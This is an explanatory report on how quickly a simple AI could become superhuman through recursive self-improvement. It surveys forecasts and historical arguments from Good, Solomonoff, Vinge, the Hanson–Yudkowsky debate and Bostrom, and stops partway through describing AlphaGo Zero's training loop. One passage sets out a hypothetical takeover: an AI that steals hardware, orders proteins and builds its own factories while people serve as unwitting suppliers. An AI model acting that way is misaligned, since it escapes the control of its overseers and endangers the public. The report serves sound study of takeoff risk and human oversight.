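# How soon a simple, unconstrained AI could become superhuman, with and without human help

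## What the question asks and how the terms are used

Computer programs already beat every human at chess and Go. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to estimate how long an artificial intelligence (AI) would need to surpass people at much more than games. Many of their estimates depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. The question is how fast this could go if the AI used a short, general learning method and nobody deliberately held it back, and how much of the speed would depend on human help.

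The answer matters for catastrophic risk because it determines how long people would have to notice a dangerous change and respond to it. OpenAI argues in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower transition is easier to make safe, since it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may choose measures that fail or do harm, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed. A faster transition makes waiting riskier, because evidence that takes two years to gather would come too late in a transition that lasts one. In September 2026, Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that several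 of the field's pioneers had given a warning to this effect.

People may also fail to notice that an AI is approaching human ability. Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) describes an argument for this that she calls only superficially plausible. According to this argument, the slowest and sharpest humans have almost identical brains, so human ability must fill a very narrow band of possible intelligence, and a developing AI would cross that band before anyone saw it was close.

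### Training, computing power and algorithmic progress

A modern AI learns its abilities from examples instead of having programmers write them line by line. Developers set up a neural network, a large web of simple connected units in which each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. During training the network works through examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, a learning algorithm changes the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold the patterns the network has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the result, often by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones.

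Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10<sup>26</sup> of them. Algorithmic progress means getting the same ability from less compute, or new abilities from the same amount. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests. In recent years the compute used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year, and one study estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves two to six times a year. These gains multiply, so a developer with five times the compute and a method three times as efficient can match what the old method would do with fifteen times the compute.

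Developers can use a better algorithm in the next training run almost at once, but a better chip has to be manufactured first. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) therefore concentrates on a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software, without more chips.

### Simple, unconstrained, superhuman

All three words in the question have a weak reading and a strong one, and the answer shifts a good deal between them.

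"Simple" can have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, which is used here, the system's abilities come from a short, general learning method rather than many hand-built parts, though it may still need a great deal of computing power. In the strong sense, the whole project is small, with few people and a modest machine. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy demonstrated the weak sense in February 2026 with *microgpt*, a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type, the family behind ChatGPT. The file holds the example documents, the network, the rule for adjusting the weights and the loops that run them. "Everything else is just efficiency," Karpathy wrote. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), an admiring commentary, grants that it may be an oversimplification to say the core technology fits in so little code. Developers spend heavily on that efficiency, and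 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million. Commercial developers also surround the core with curated data, several rounds of refinement, filters and tools.

An "unconstrained" AI is free of deliberate pauses, required waits and safety limits but still subject to physics and economics. No real system escapes every limit, such as shortages of chips and electricity or the time an experiment takes to run, so the weaker sense is more useful. Forecasters usually use the word in this sense too. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* assumes no slowdown by governments or developers, and also rules out large catastrophes and serious breaks in supply chains. Eli Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assume only "no substantial deliberate slowdown". An unconstrained AI would, for example,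 be free of any coordinated slowdown between laboratories. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the AI company Anthropic wants laboratories to prepare for one in case models begin building their own successors.

"Superhuman" is the most ambiguous of these terms. It means better than the best human experts at a stated task, so it means little unless the task is named. A chess program is superhuman at one game. An AI that outperforms the best researchers at AI research is a much bigger advance, because it can speed up its own development, and one that outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task is a bigger advance still. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, has named several stages in this progression.

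| Milestone | Where the AI surpasses people |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research: it does the best human coder's work, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Automated Coder | Coding, by a commercial test: the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI research as a whole: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
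| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks: it outdoes top human experts |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, by a wide margin: its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The group's definitions have changed, which makes its forecasts harder to compare. In *Takeoff Forecast*, an SAR has to match the best human researcher while working 30 times faster, with 30 copies for every researcher at the company. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were using the looser test in the table. The commercial test for the Automated Coder comes from *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). For TED-AI, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) requires only that the AI be "at least as good as" top experts, which is slightly easier than outdoing them.

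### A date and a duration

"How soon" combines two quantities, the date when rapid improvement starts and the time from then until the AI is superhuman at the task in question. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by how long it takes. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* traces this measure to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe because humanity would have time to coordinate.

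A forecast that gives only the year superintelligence arrives leaves out how long people would have to watch the process and correct it. Suppose Ana expects rapid improvement to start in 10 years and to reach superintelligence six months later. Boris agrees about the start but thinks the rest will take 20 years. Clara agrees with Ana about the six months but expects the start in 29 and a half years. Boris and Clara both expect superintelligence in 30 years, but people would have two decades to correct the process if Boris is right and half a year if Clara is.

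The date of human-level AI and the length of the takeoff that follows may still influence each other. OpenAI's 2023 statement, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, considers four combinations, with human-level AI arriving soon or much later and takeoff being slow or fast. Many at the company thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. Part of their reasoning concerned a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers have not yet put to use. If chips keep improving for decades before anyone finds the right method, there will be plenty of hardware to run it on, and takeoff could be abrupt. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends a similar position, but concedes that a late start with an equally slow takeoff looks better still, since it adds time before human-level AI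 without taking any away afterwards. A commenter on the forum post argued that a very early start would also leave an overhang, because developers would not yet have pushed computing power to its limit. The link between date and duration is therefore disputed, and an estimate of one does not provide an estimate of the other.

Neither end of the interval can be dated exactly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that self-improvement will have no exact starting moment, but thinks it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved and each advance speeding up the next. Mowshowitz also separates several timelines that forecasters tend to confuse, including the time until an AI has some ability, the time until it changes the physical world, and the time until a point of no return, after which human decisions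 no longer alter the outcome. The last matters most to anyone worried about catastrophe, and it could come before superintelligence.

Chess shows how much the time AI takes to become superhuman depends on the starting level. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, recounts that programs took about four decades to get from the level of human beginners to beating the world champion Garry Kasparov. AISafety.info's introductory article, *The road from human level to superintelligent AI may be*, notes that only years passed between programs matching the best players and becoming far stronger. Both accounts are right, because Grace counts from beginner level and AISafety.info counts from champion level. Chess is also one narrow task, and people improved the programs, so neither figure carries over directly to an AI that improves itself.

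Theory does not narrow the range much either. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* surveyed research on human expertise and found no nontrivial lower bound on the time an AI might need to become superhuman. At the other extreme, in some simulated runs of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the intelligence explosion stalls and superintelligence arrives only after more computing power becomes available.

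### What people contribute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that a developer needs extensive data, specialised labour and large-scale computing resources to build a leading system. Each is a form of human help, and an AI might learn to do without one while still relying heavily on the others.

Examples are the most familiar kind of human help. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and human workers label data and judge answers during later training. As substitutes, developers can generate artificial data and, in mathematics or programming, reward answers that an automatic check finds correct. A model can also learn from the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation. This only passes on the human examples indirectly, and according to the report, it cannot directly improve the most advanced abilities.

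People also supply labour and judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide software research into carrying out experiments (writing, running and monitoring the code) and selecting them (having ideas, setting priorities and interpreting the results). They think carrying out experiments is easier to automate, because it is easier to check whether code works than whether an idea was worth trying. The AI Futures Project calls skill at selection "research taste". A system could write all of its developer's code and still depend on people to decide what to write.

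The remaining kind of help is hardware and money. Somebody has to make the chips, build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Forecasters who imagine AI doing research "without humans" nearly always assume that this support continues, so the phrase implies less independence than it seems to. Even a program that learns a game with no human examples uses a learning method that researchers developed and machines that somebody bought.

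### Humans alone, humans with AI, AI alone

To show how much help matters, this report compares three cases that have the same goal but differ in who does the research. In the humans-alone case, people do all the research without using AI to speed it up, and the time they would need is called the human-only time. Kokotajlo and Lifland define this time strictly, with a fixed number of researchers, a fixed stock of hardware and no training run larger than the one that produced the starting AI. In the humans-and-AI case, researchers on the same project can use its AI however they like. In the AI-alone case, people provide no further labour or judgement, but the machines keep running and the existing training data remains available.

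A single number, the progress multiplier, connects humans alone to humans with AI. It is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with humans alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate it with a multiplier of 5, at which one week of work with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without. The calendar time for a step is then

calendar time = human-only time ÷ progress multiplier.

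A step that would take people 10 years by themselves takes 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years if the multiplier stays at 5. It takes less if the multiplier rises along the way, as it would if each improvement in the AI made it a better assistant for the next. Both the human-only time and the multiplier are hard to know. The human-only time is always an estimate, because nobody can watch a leading laboratory repeat its work without AI.

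We can't tell from a multiplier of 5 how fast the AI would make progress alone. It might write excellent code but be unable to tell a promising idea from a dull one. Without people, progress might then drop to half the pace of humans alone, and the 10-year step would take 20 years. The SAR milestone in the table above is roughly the point where AI alone becomes at least as good as the best humans alone, so that it would take about 10 years or less to complete the step. By then, humans and AI together may already have been progressing much faster than either could separately.

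The progress multiplier also differs from labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress by some factor is a much bigger achievement than making employees more productive by the same factor. Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the chips to finish their experiments. If a project spends half its time on researchers' work and half waiting for experiments, and the two never overlap, a labour uplift of 2 cuts a 10-year step to 7.5 years, a progress multiplier of only about 1.3.

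## 1965 to 2014: the first estimates, from hours to decades

Researchers worked out most of the arguments about self-improving AI long before anyone could test them. Between the 1960s and 2014, they estimated that going from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level would take anywhere from a few hours to several decades. They disagreed about how hard each improvement would be and how long human help would remain useful.

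### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay that appeared in print the following year, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
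2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are fairly safe. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step requires an assumption that Good did not defend, that the gains don't shrink from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor manages a further 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but capability levels off at about 21% above that of the first machine. This series satisfies the first three steps without producing the explosion that Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow.

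Good's argument also leaves out time. The time an AI takes to produce its successor, one round of the loop, is called the generation time. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit into two years. If every round takes a year, ten rounds take ten years. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements are made first, ten rounds take 1,023 years. Good's premises allow all three. Good (1962) came closest to giving a speed in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he expected work on pressing problems, such as those of medicine, to make "giant strides every month". A note to that essay defines "explosive" very loosely, as far faster than any science had moved before.

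Good was more specific about how engineers would reach the starting point. His 1962 essay begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the intelligence of a human baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton only a small percentage more. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms, so the human part should be a small addition. By 1964 he thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would cost about twice as much as one with ordinary human intellect. Katja Grace's narrow band of human ability, from the previous section, is a similar idea and has the same weakness, which is that the time evolution took over a step is a poor guide to what the step would cost an engineer.

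Good's dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, "for what it is worth", and two years later he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built within the twentieth century. His description of the machine, which would count as a simple AI in the weak sense, has held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment and handle ordinary language well. Its builders would not have to solve every problem about meaning first, because the network might learn meanings much as a child does.

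People play a large part in this account until the explosion starts. They teach the machine. Good also expected that, before the machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and computers in very close partnership, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination. He hoped that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980 would attract large grants for the rest of the project.

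### Solomonoff's equations

Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff, who had long worked on machines that learn from data, estimated how long a series of AI milestones would take in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). The first was a general theory of problem solving, which Solomonoff considered the main bottleneck and placed 1 to 50 years away, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Another 5 to 10 years might bring a machine that could usefully work on improving itself, and one that could read almost any English text. A machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in fields such as mathematics and science would follow within a few more years. After that, it should not take much more than ten years to build ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer science community. If "a few" means three, the 2-to-25-year range puts this last milestone between about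 2005 and 2033.

The equations describe what happens next. They use three quantities:

- *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people. It starts at 1.
- *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- *R* is the rate of spending on AI computers. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has.

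Solomonoff then assumed that

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that a community of size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years, the rate at the time, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating removes x and leaves

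dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The squared term makes this growth much faster than exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but here, once the community is large, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, and the community reaches infinite size on a definite date.

| Spending rate R | Years until the equations reach infinity |
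|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 |

Solving the equation exactly gives times about a tenth of a year shorter. Even cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because the budget only starts the growth, and most of it comes from the feedback.

To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but only about $100 million in 2025 if prices kept halving every four years. Spending $10 million a year from 2025 on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" 11 years later, in about 2036.

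Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, and took it as a sign that the equations stop working somewhere before that point. He still thought research capacity was very likely to grow a hundredfold over the 11 years. He compared this to receiving relativity, quantum mechanics, aircraft, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all in one year.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that computing will keep getting cheaper. Solomonoff admitted that he had only a faith, based on past performance, that this would continue beyond the technologies then in sight. The second is that twice as many researchers will always make the price fall twice as fast, however much of the easy work is already done. Growth models from 2025 and 2026 drop the second assumption, and their results depend heavily on how quickly research gets harder.

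In an afterthought, Solomonoff worried that the hardware estimate was 3 to 10 times too low. If the cost of computing halved every four years, that would delay the date by about 6 to 13 years. But one large machine might be much more productive than the same computing power divided among separate scientists, because its parts could share all their information. That would bring the date forward.

The model is less useful for predicting how a simple AI would progress alone, because all of its acceleration comes from cheaper hardware, which somebody has to design, manufacture and pay for. An AI confined to the computer it started on would gain nothing from cheaper new machines. The equations also leave out better software, the main route in later forecasts.

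### Vinge's window and the second route

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its best-known name, the "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because a critic had observed that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years.

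The window depended largely on steady improvement in hardware and on estimates of how much hardware a mind needs. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave hardware short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come if this second minority was right.

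Vinge did not calculate how long the process would take. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman machine woke up, and answered only with an analogy to the rise of humankind. His argument for speed was also an analogy. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster than people do might outpace them in the same way. This is a reason to expect rapid change, but it does not show whether the change would take a month or a decade.

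Vinge also distinguished between two kinds of superhuman mind, which many later estimates blur together. He called a human-like mind running much faster than a brain "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be qualitatively better, and extra speed alone might not produce one. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever have a human insight.

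The essay's second route to superhuman intelligence involves people throughout. In what Vinge called intelligence amplification, better computers, networks and interfaces make people more capable, until a person and a machine together count as superhuman. Vinge thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing humans, while AI researchers would first have to work out what a mind is and then build one. Vinge wrote that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. The projects Vinge suggested included human-computer teams in which software searches through a problem and displays it so that a person's intuition can guide the search.

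On this route, human help could bring the date forward a great deal, because a partnership of human and machine can become superhuman while the machine alone is still far below human level in some respects. The date would also be hard to identify. Vinge's later notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), contrast a hard takeoff with a soft one that lasts years, in which people might still be arguing about when it began and ended. In notes for another talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the original window of dates. As of December 2026, about four years of that window remain.

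### Seed AI and the debate with Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed starting with something much smaller, a simple program called a "seed AI" that could rewrite itself. Its builders would only have to make it good enough at programming to improve its own code, without giving it expert knowledge or superhuman ability. Each version should then be better at improving the code than the last. People would write the seed and provide a computer, and the program would make all further improvements itself. Of the early proposals, this is the closest to a simple AI that becomes superhuman alone.

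Yudkowsky argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected that at some point one project's AI would pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or hours, which both men called "foom". Hanson expected many firms to make gains with many tools and adopt one another's improvements, so no single project would get that far ahead.

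Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Hanson counted at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the world economy's growth rate.

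The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He had a skilled team, years to work and an excellent idea of what was coming. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson did not think Engelbart was missing a few key ideas, and doubted that seeing modern software would have helped him much. Useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

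Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a better text editor helps a programmer a little but doesn't change the programmer's brain. An AI that improves its own thinking also improves its ability to make the next improvement. Yudkowsky called this property "recursivity" and thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson was not sure what the term added, and saw no reason to think an AI's lead would build on itself more than a human team's would.

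Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much information would leak between competitors. Hanson listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices. He also listed conditions that hold the leader back, such as shared standards and information that rivals can copy. Farming and industry had spread with much less inequality between competitors than the earliest innovations in the history of life, and Hanson attributed this mainly to more information leaking. Yudkowsky accepted these conditions and added that projects with different values would have less reason to share.

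If the decisive discovery is one short program, a single group could make it without help from thousands of others, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But a short program is also easy to steal, describe or rediscover, and this supports Hanson's view.

### Brain size, speed and diminishing returns

After the debate, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement more exactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He reduced it to one question: how much does an AI's thinking improve when the AI uses it to improve itself? He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built from uranium bricks in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

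The reactor ran at k = 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, slowly enough for the physicists to shut it down after 28 minutes. Growth was slow because the reaction could not sustain itself without a small fraction of neutrons that were released after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster. Yudkowsky used the reactor only as an illustration, but it shows what Good's argument left out. Whether growth continues depends on the return from each round, and its speed depends heavily on how long each round takes.

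In one of the three possible worlds Yudkowsky described, an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns diminish steeply. For many problems in computer science, each equal step in performance requires several times as much computing as the last. If an AI's gain is only the logarithm of its effort, a million units of work might return 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 gives 1,000,006 units of work, which return about 6.000003. Self-improvement then stops almost immediately, even if the AI started out as capable as a great mathematician.

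In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy. AI takes over more and more of the work and growth speeds up gradually, but no single system contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Growth would still be fast by ordinary standards. Hanson had predicted that a world economy with machine intelligence would double every one to twelve months, and at one doubling a month it would grow about four-thousandfold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about who would make the gains than about whether the world would change quickly.

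The third case is the explosion, with k well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky's main evidence for it came from brain evolution. He argued that if intelligence had steeply diminishing returns, evolution should have needed vastly more time for each new advance, but the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted in a footnote that this version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution changed the brain's wiring as well as its size, so we can't tell from the record how much a larger brain would achieve by itself, which is the relevant comparison for an AI that simply acquires more chips.

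Size does give an AI an obvious advantage. People can't use the profits of an invention to grow a larger brain, but an AI could buy or steal access to many times more hardware without waiting for a new chip factory. In 1962, Good had considered two possible limits on brain size. Human heads may be about as large as they can get before people become top-heavy, which would not limit a machine. Or brains may become impossible to organise beyond a certain number of neurons, as some companies and countries are too large to run well, and this limit would apply to machines too.

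The argument from speed is similar. People invented agriculture, science and computers without making their own neurons faster, whereas an AI that helped design a faster processor could run on it. Good had expected computer components to switch perhaps a million times faster than neurons. A mind sped up that much would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Physical experiments would still take as long as before, so the advantage would be greatest in subjects like mathematics and programming, where ideas can be checked on the computer itself.

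In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI starts by improving its software and renting machines, which take the least time. By the time it exhausts these improvements, it is intelligent enough to design proteins, order them from laboratories that deliver in as little as 72 hours, and use them to build its own molecular factories. At this stage people help only as unwitting suppliers. Yudkowsky gave no dates for these steps, and he listed the date of an explosion among the things that researchers would like to know but probably can't.

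### What experts said in 2011 and 2012

There was no expert consensus to settle the matter. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers and other academics to ask about the risks of AI. He asked how likely it was that an AI with human-level skill at science, mathematics, engineering and programming could modify itself to reach vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or less than five years. He also asked by what year they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI.

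| Respondent | 50% chance of human-level AI by | Chance of a rapid rise afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2020 | Near certainty, unless the builders use "dumb techniques" |
| Monica Anderson | 2026 | 0.00% |
| Shane Legg | 2028 | No figure; it could be very fast or impossible |
| Eray Ozkural | 2030 | 10% for becoming a thousand times faster than a human within five years |
| Kevin Korb | 2200 | About 0% if the AI is a copy of a scanned brain; otherwise hard to guess |

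The two columns are largely unrelated. Loosemore and Anderson, for example, both expected human-level AI soon but disagreed sharply about what would follow. Anderson argued that an AI could not redesign itself without understanding what makes a mind understand things better, and that this work would run into severely diminishing returns. Loosemore pointed out that engineers could at least raise the clock speed.

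Some of the reasons are more useful than the figures. Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thought that the people who understood a human-level system would probably make it significantly superhuman themselves, and that the machine would likely improve itself only after that. Laurent Orseau expected relatively slow progress, because natural selection would probably have found any easy way to improve the brain's software. William Uther asked why, if anything above human level improves itself explosively, research laboratories had not already done so, since fifty researchers together are cleverer than one and can work on making better laboratories.

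J. Storrs Hall argued that an AI would become superhuman faster the later it was built. In 1970 all the computers in the world might have been just enough to run one human-equivalent program, and improving itself to superhuman level would have been far beyond it. Hall thought this would probably be trivial by 2050, when computing would be extremely cheap and the necessary algorithms freely available. OpenAI used this overhang argument a decade after Hall to support an early start. Hall also noted that much of science is experiment and data gathering, which are limited more by resources than by intelligence.

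Several respondents objected to the question. An early wording asked about a "human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) with a fast internet connection. Uther asked whether this meant the system before or after the twenty years of learning a human gets, and added that years of internet access had not made Uther superhuman. Others complained that "human-level" treats intelligence as a single quantity, when programs already beat people at some tasks and fail badly at others. Peter Gacs replied that the question assumed a science-fiction scenario. Kruel reworded the question during the series to name particular skills, and some readers thought the answers improved.

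The complaint is fair, and it affects the figures because Ozkural's 10% refers to speed and Anderson's zero refers to understanding, so they are answers to different questions. The wording also put hours, days and five years into one question, and it's impossible to tell from a single percentage which of them a respondent had in mind. Kruel also didn't choose the experts systematically. He wrote to people with good reputations and to people others suggested. The replies show how much informed people disagreed, but averaging them would be meaningless.

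### Bostrom's rate of improvement and the crossover

In the late 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom used estimates of the brain's processing power to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with how long the transition to superhuman AI would take. In a review, Brundage (2015) judged the book much clearer and more rigorous than earlier work on the subject.

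Bostrom put the disagreement into one fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent on making the system more intelligent, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires. A fizzle occurs when recalcitrance rises faster than effort, and an explosion when effort rises faster than recalcitrance. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days.

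At first, people supply nearly all the optimisation power. The system contributes more as it improves, until it reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, the point where it starts to contribute more to its own improvement than people do. If recalcitrance stays constant, people working at a steady pace produce steady gains, but a system improving itself produces exponential gains because each one increases the effort it can put into the next.

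In an invented example, people supply 10 units of effort a year, the system supplies as many units as its level of ability, and each one-level gain takes 10 units. The system starts at level 1 and reaches the crossover at level 10, where its effort equals people's. It gets there in about 6 years with human help and about 23 without. Going from level 10 to level 100 takes about 17 years with help and 23 without. Human help makes the first stretch almost four times as fast, but the second only about a third faster. If Bostrom is right about the crossover, human help mainly affects when rapid improvement starts and has much less effect on how long it takes.

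The example grows only exponentially because it holds recalcitrance constant. If each gain required more effort in proportion to the system's level, a system working alone would improve at a steady pace. If each gain required less effort than the last, growth would be faster than exponential. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could well be low around human level, because the system might be able to expand onto existing hardware and could learn a great deal by reading what people had written. Solomonoff had likewise expected a machine that could read English to improve very rapidly. Bostrom concluded that a slow takeoff was improbable.

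The fraction organises the argument well, but nobody had a way to measure its numerator or denominator. Locating the crossover also requires separating the two contributions and comparing their sizes. This is easy with the invented units above but much harder in a laboratory where researchers choose the experiments and an AI runs them, because removing either the researchers or the AI might stop the work altogether.

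### Scoring the debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky's central disagreement can't be settled until an AI goes through takeoff or clearly fails to. Even so, both sides have claimed support from later events. Yudkowsky, for example, counted the Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for a fast, local rise. In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, searched the debate for smaller predictions that could already be checked.

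Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts into a database by hand. Hanson had defended it, while Yudkowsky had expected little from it, and the most capable AIs turned out to learn from data with fairly general methods. Hanson did better on whether progress would spread between projects. Yudkowsky had doubted that an improvement in one AI project would help the others much, but developers worldwide adopted the same network designs and training techniques from one another's published papers. Overall, 1a3orn judged that Hanson had probably done slightly better, and that weighting the topics differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

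## 2016 to 2018: a game player that learned without human examples

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind published a measurement of how long a simple system took to become superhuman at the board game Go without human examples. The earlier debates had lacked such a measurement. In Go, two players compete for territory by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. The program, AlphaGo Zero, began by playing at random. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

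Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by learning from human games. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, used two neural networks. DeepMind first trained one to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it through games against itself. The other learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol 4–1, worked in much the same way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind dropped the human games and merged the two networks into one.

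### The training loop

Given a position, AlphaGo Zero's network returns a probability for every possible move, along with a number between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win) for the player whose turn it is. The weights are random at first, so both outputs are useless. Training then repeats five steps:

1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 short simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
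2. The program counts how often the search tried each move. These counts give a new set of move probabilities, usually much better than the network's own, and the program uses them to choose its move.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to bring the network's probabilities closer to the search's, and its forecast closer to the actual result.
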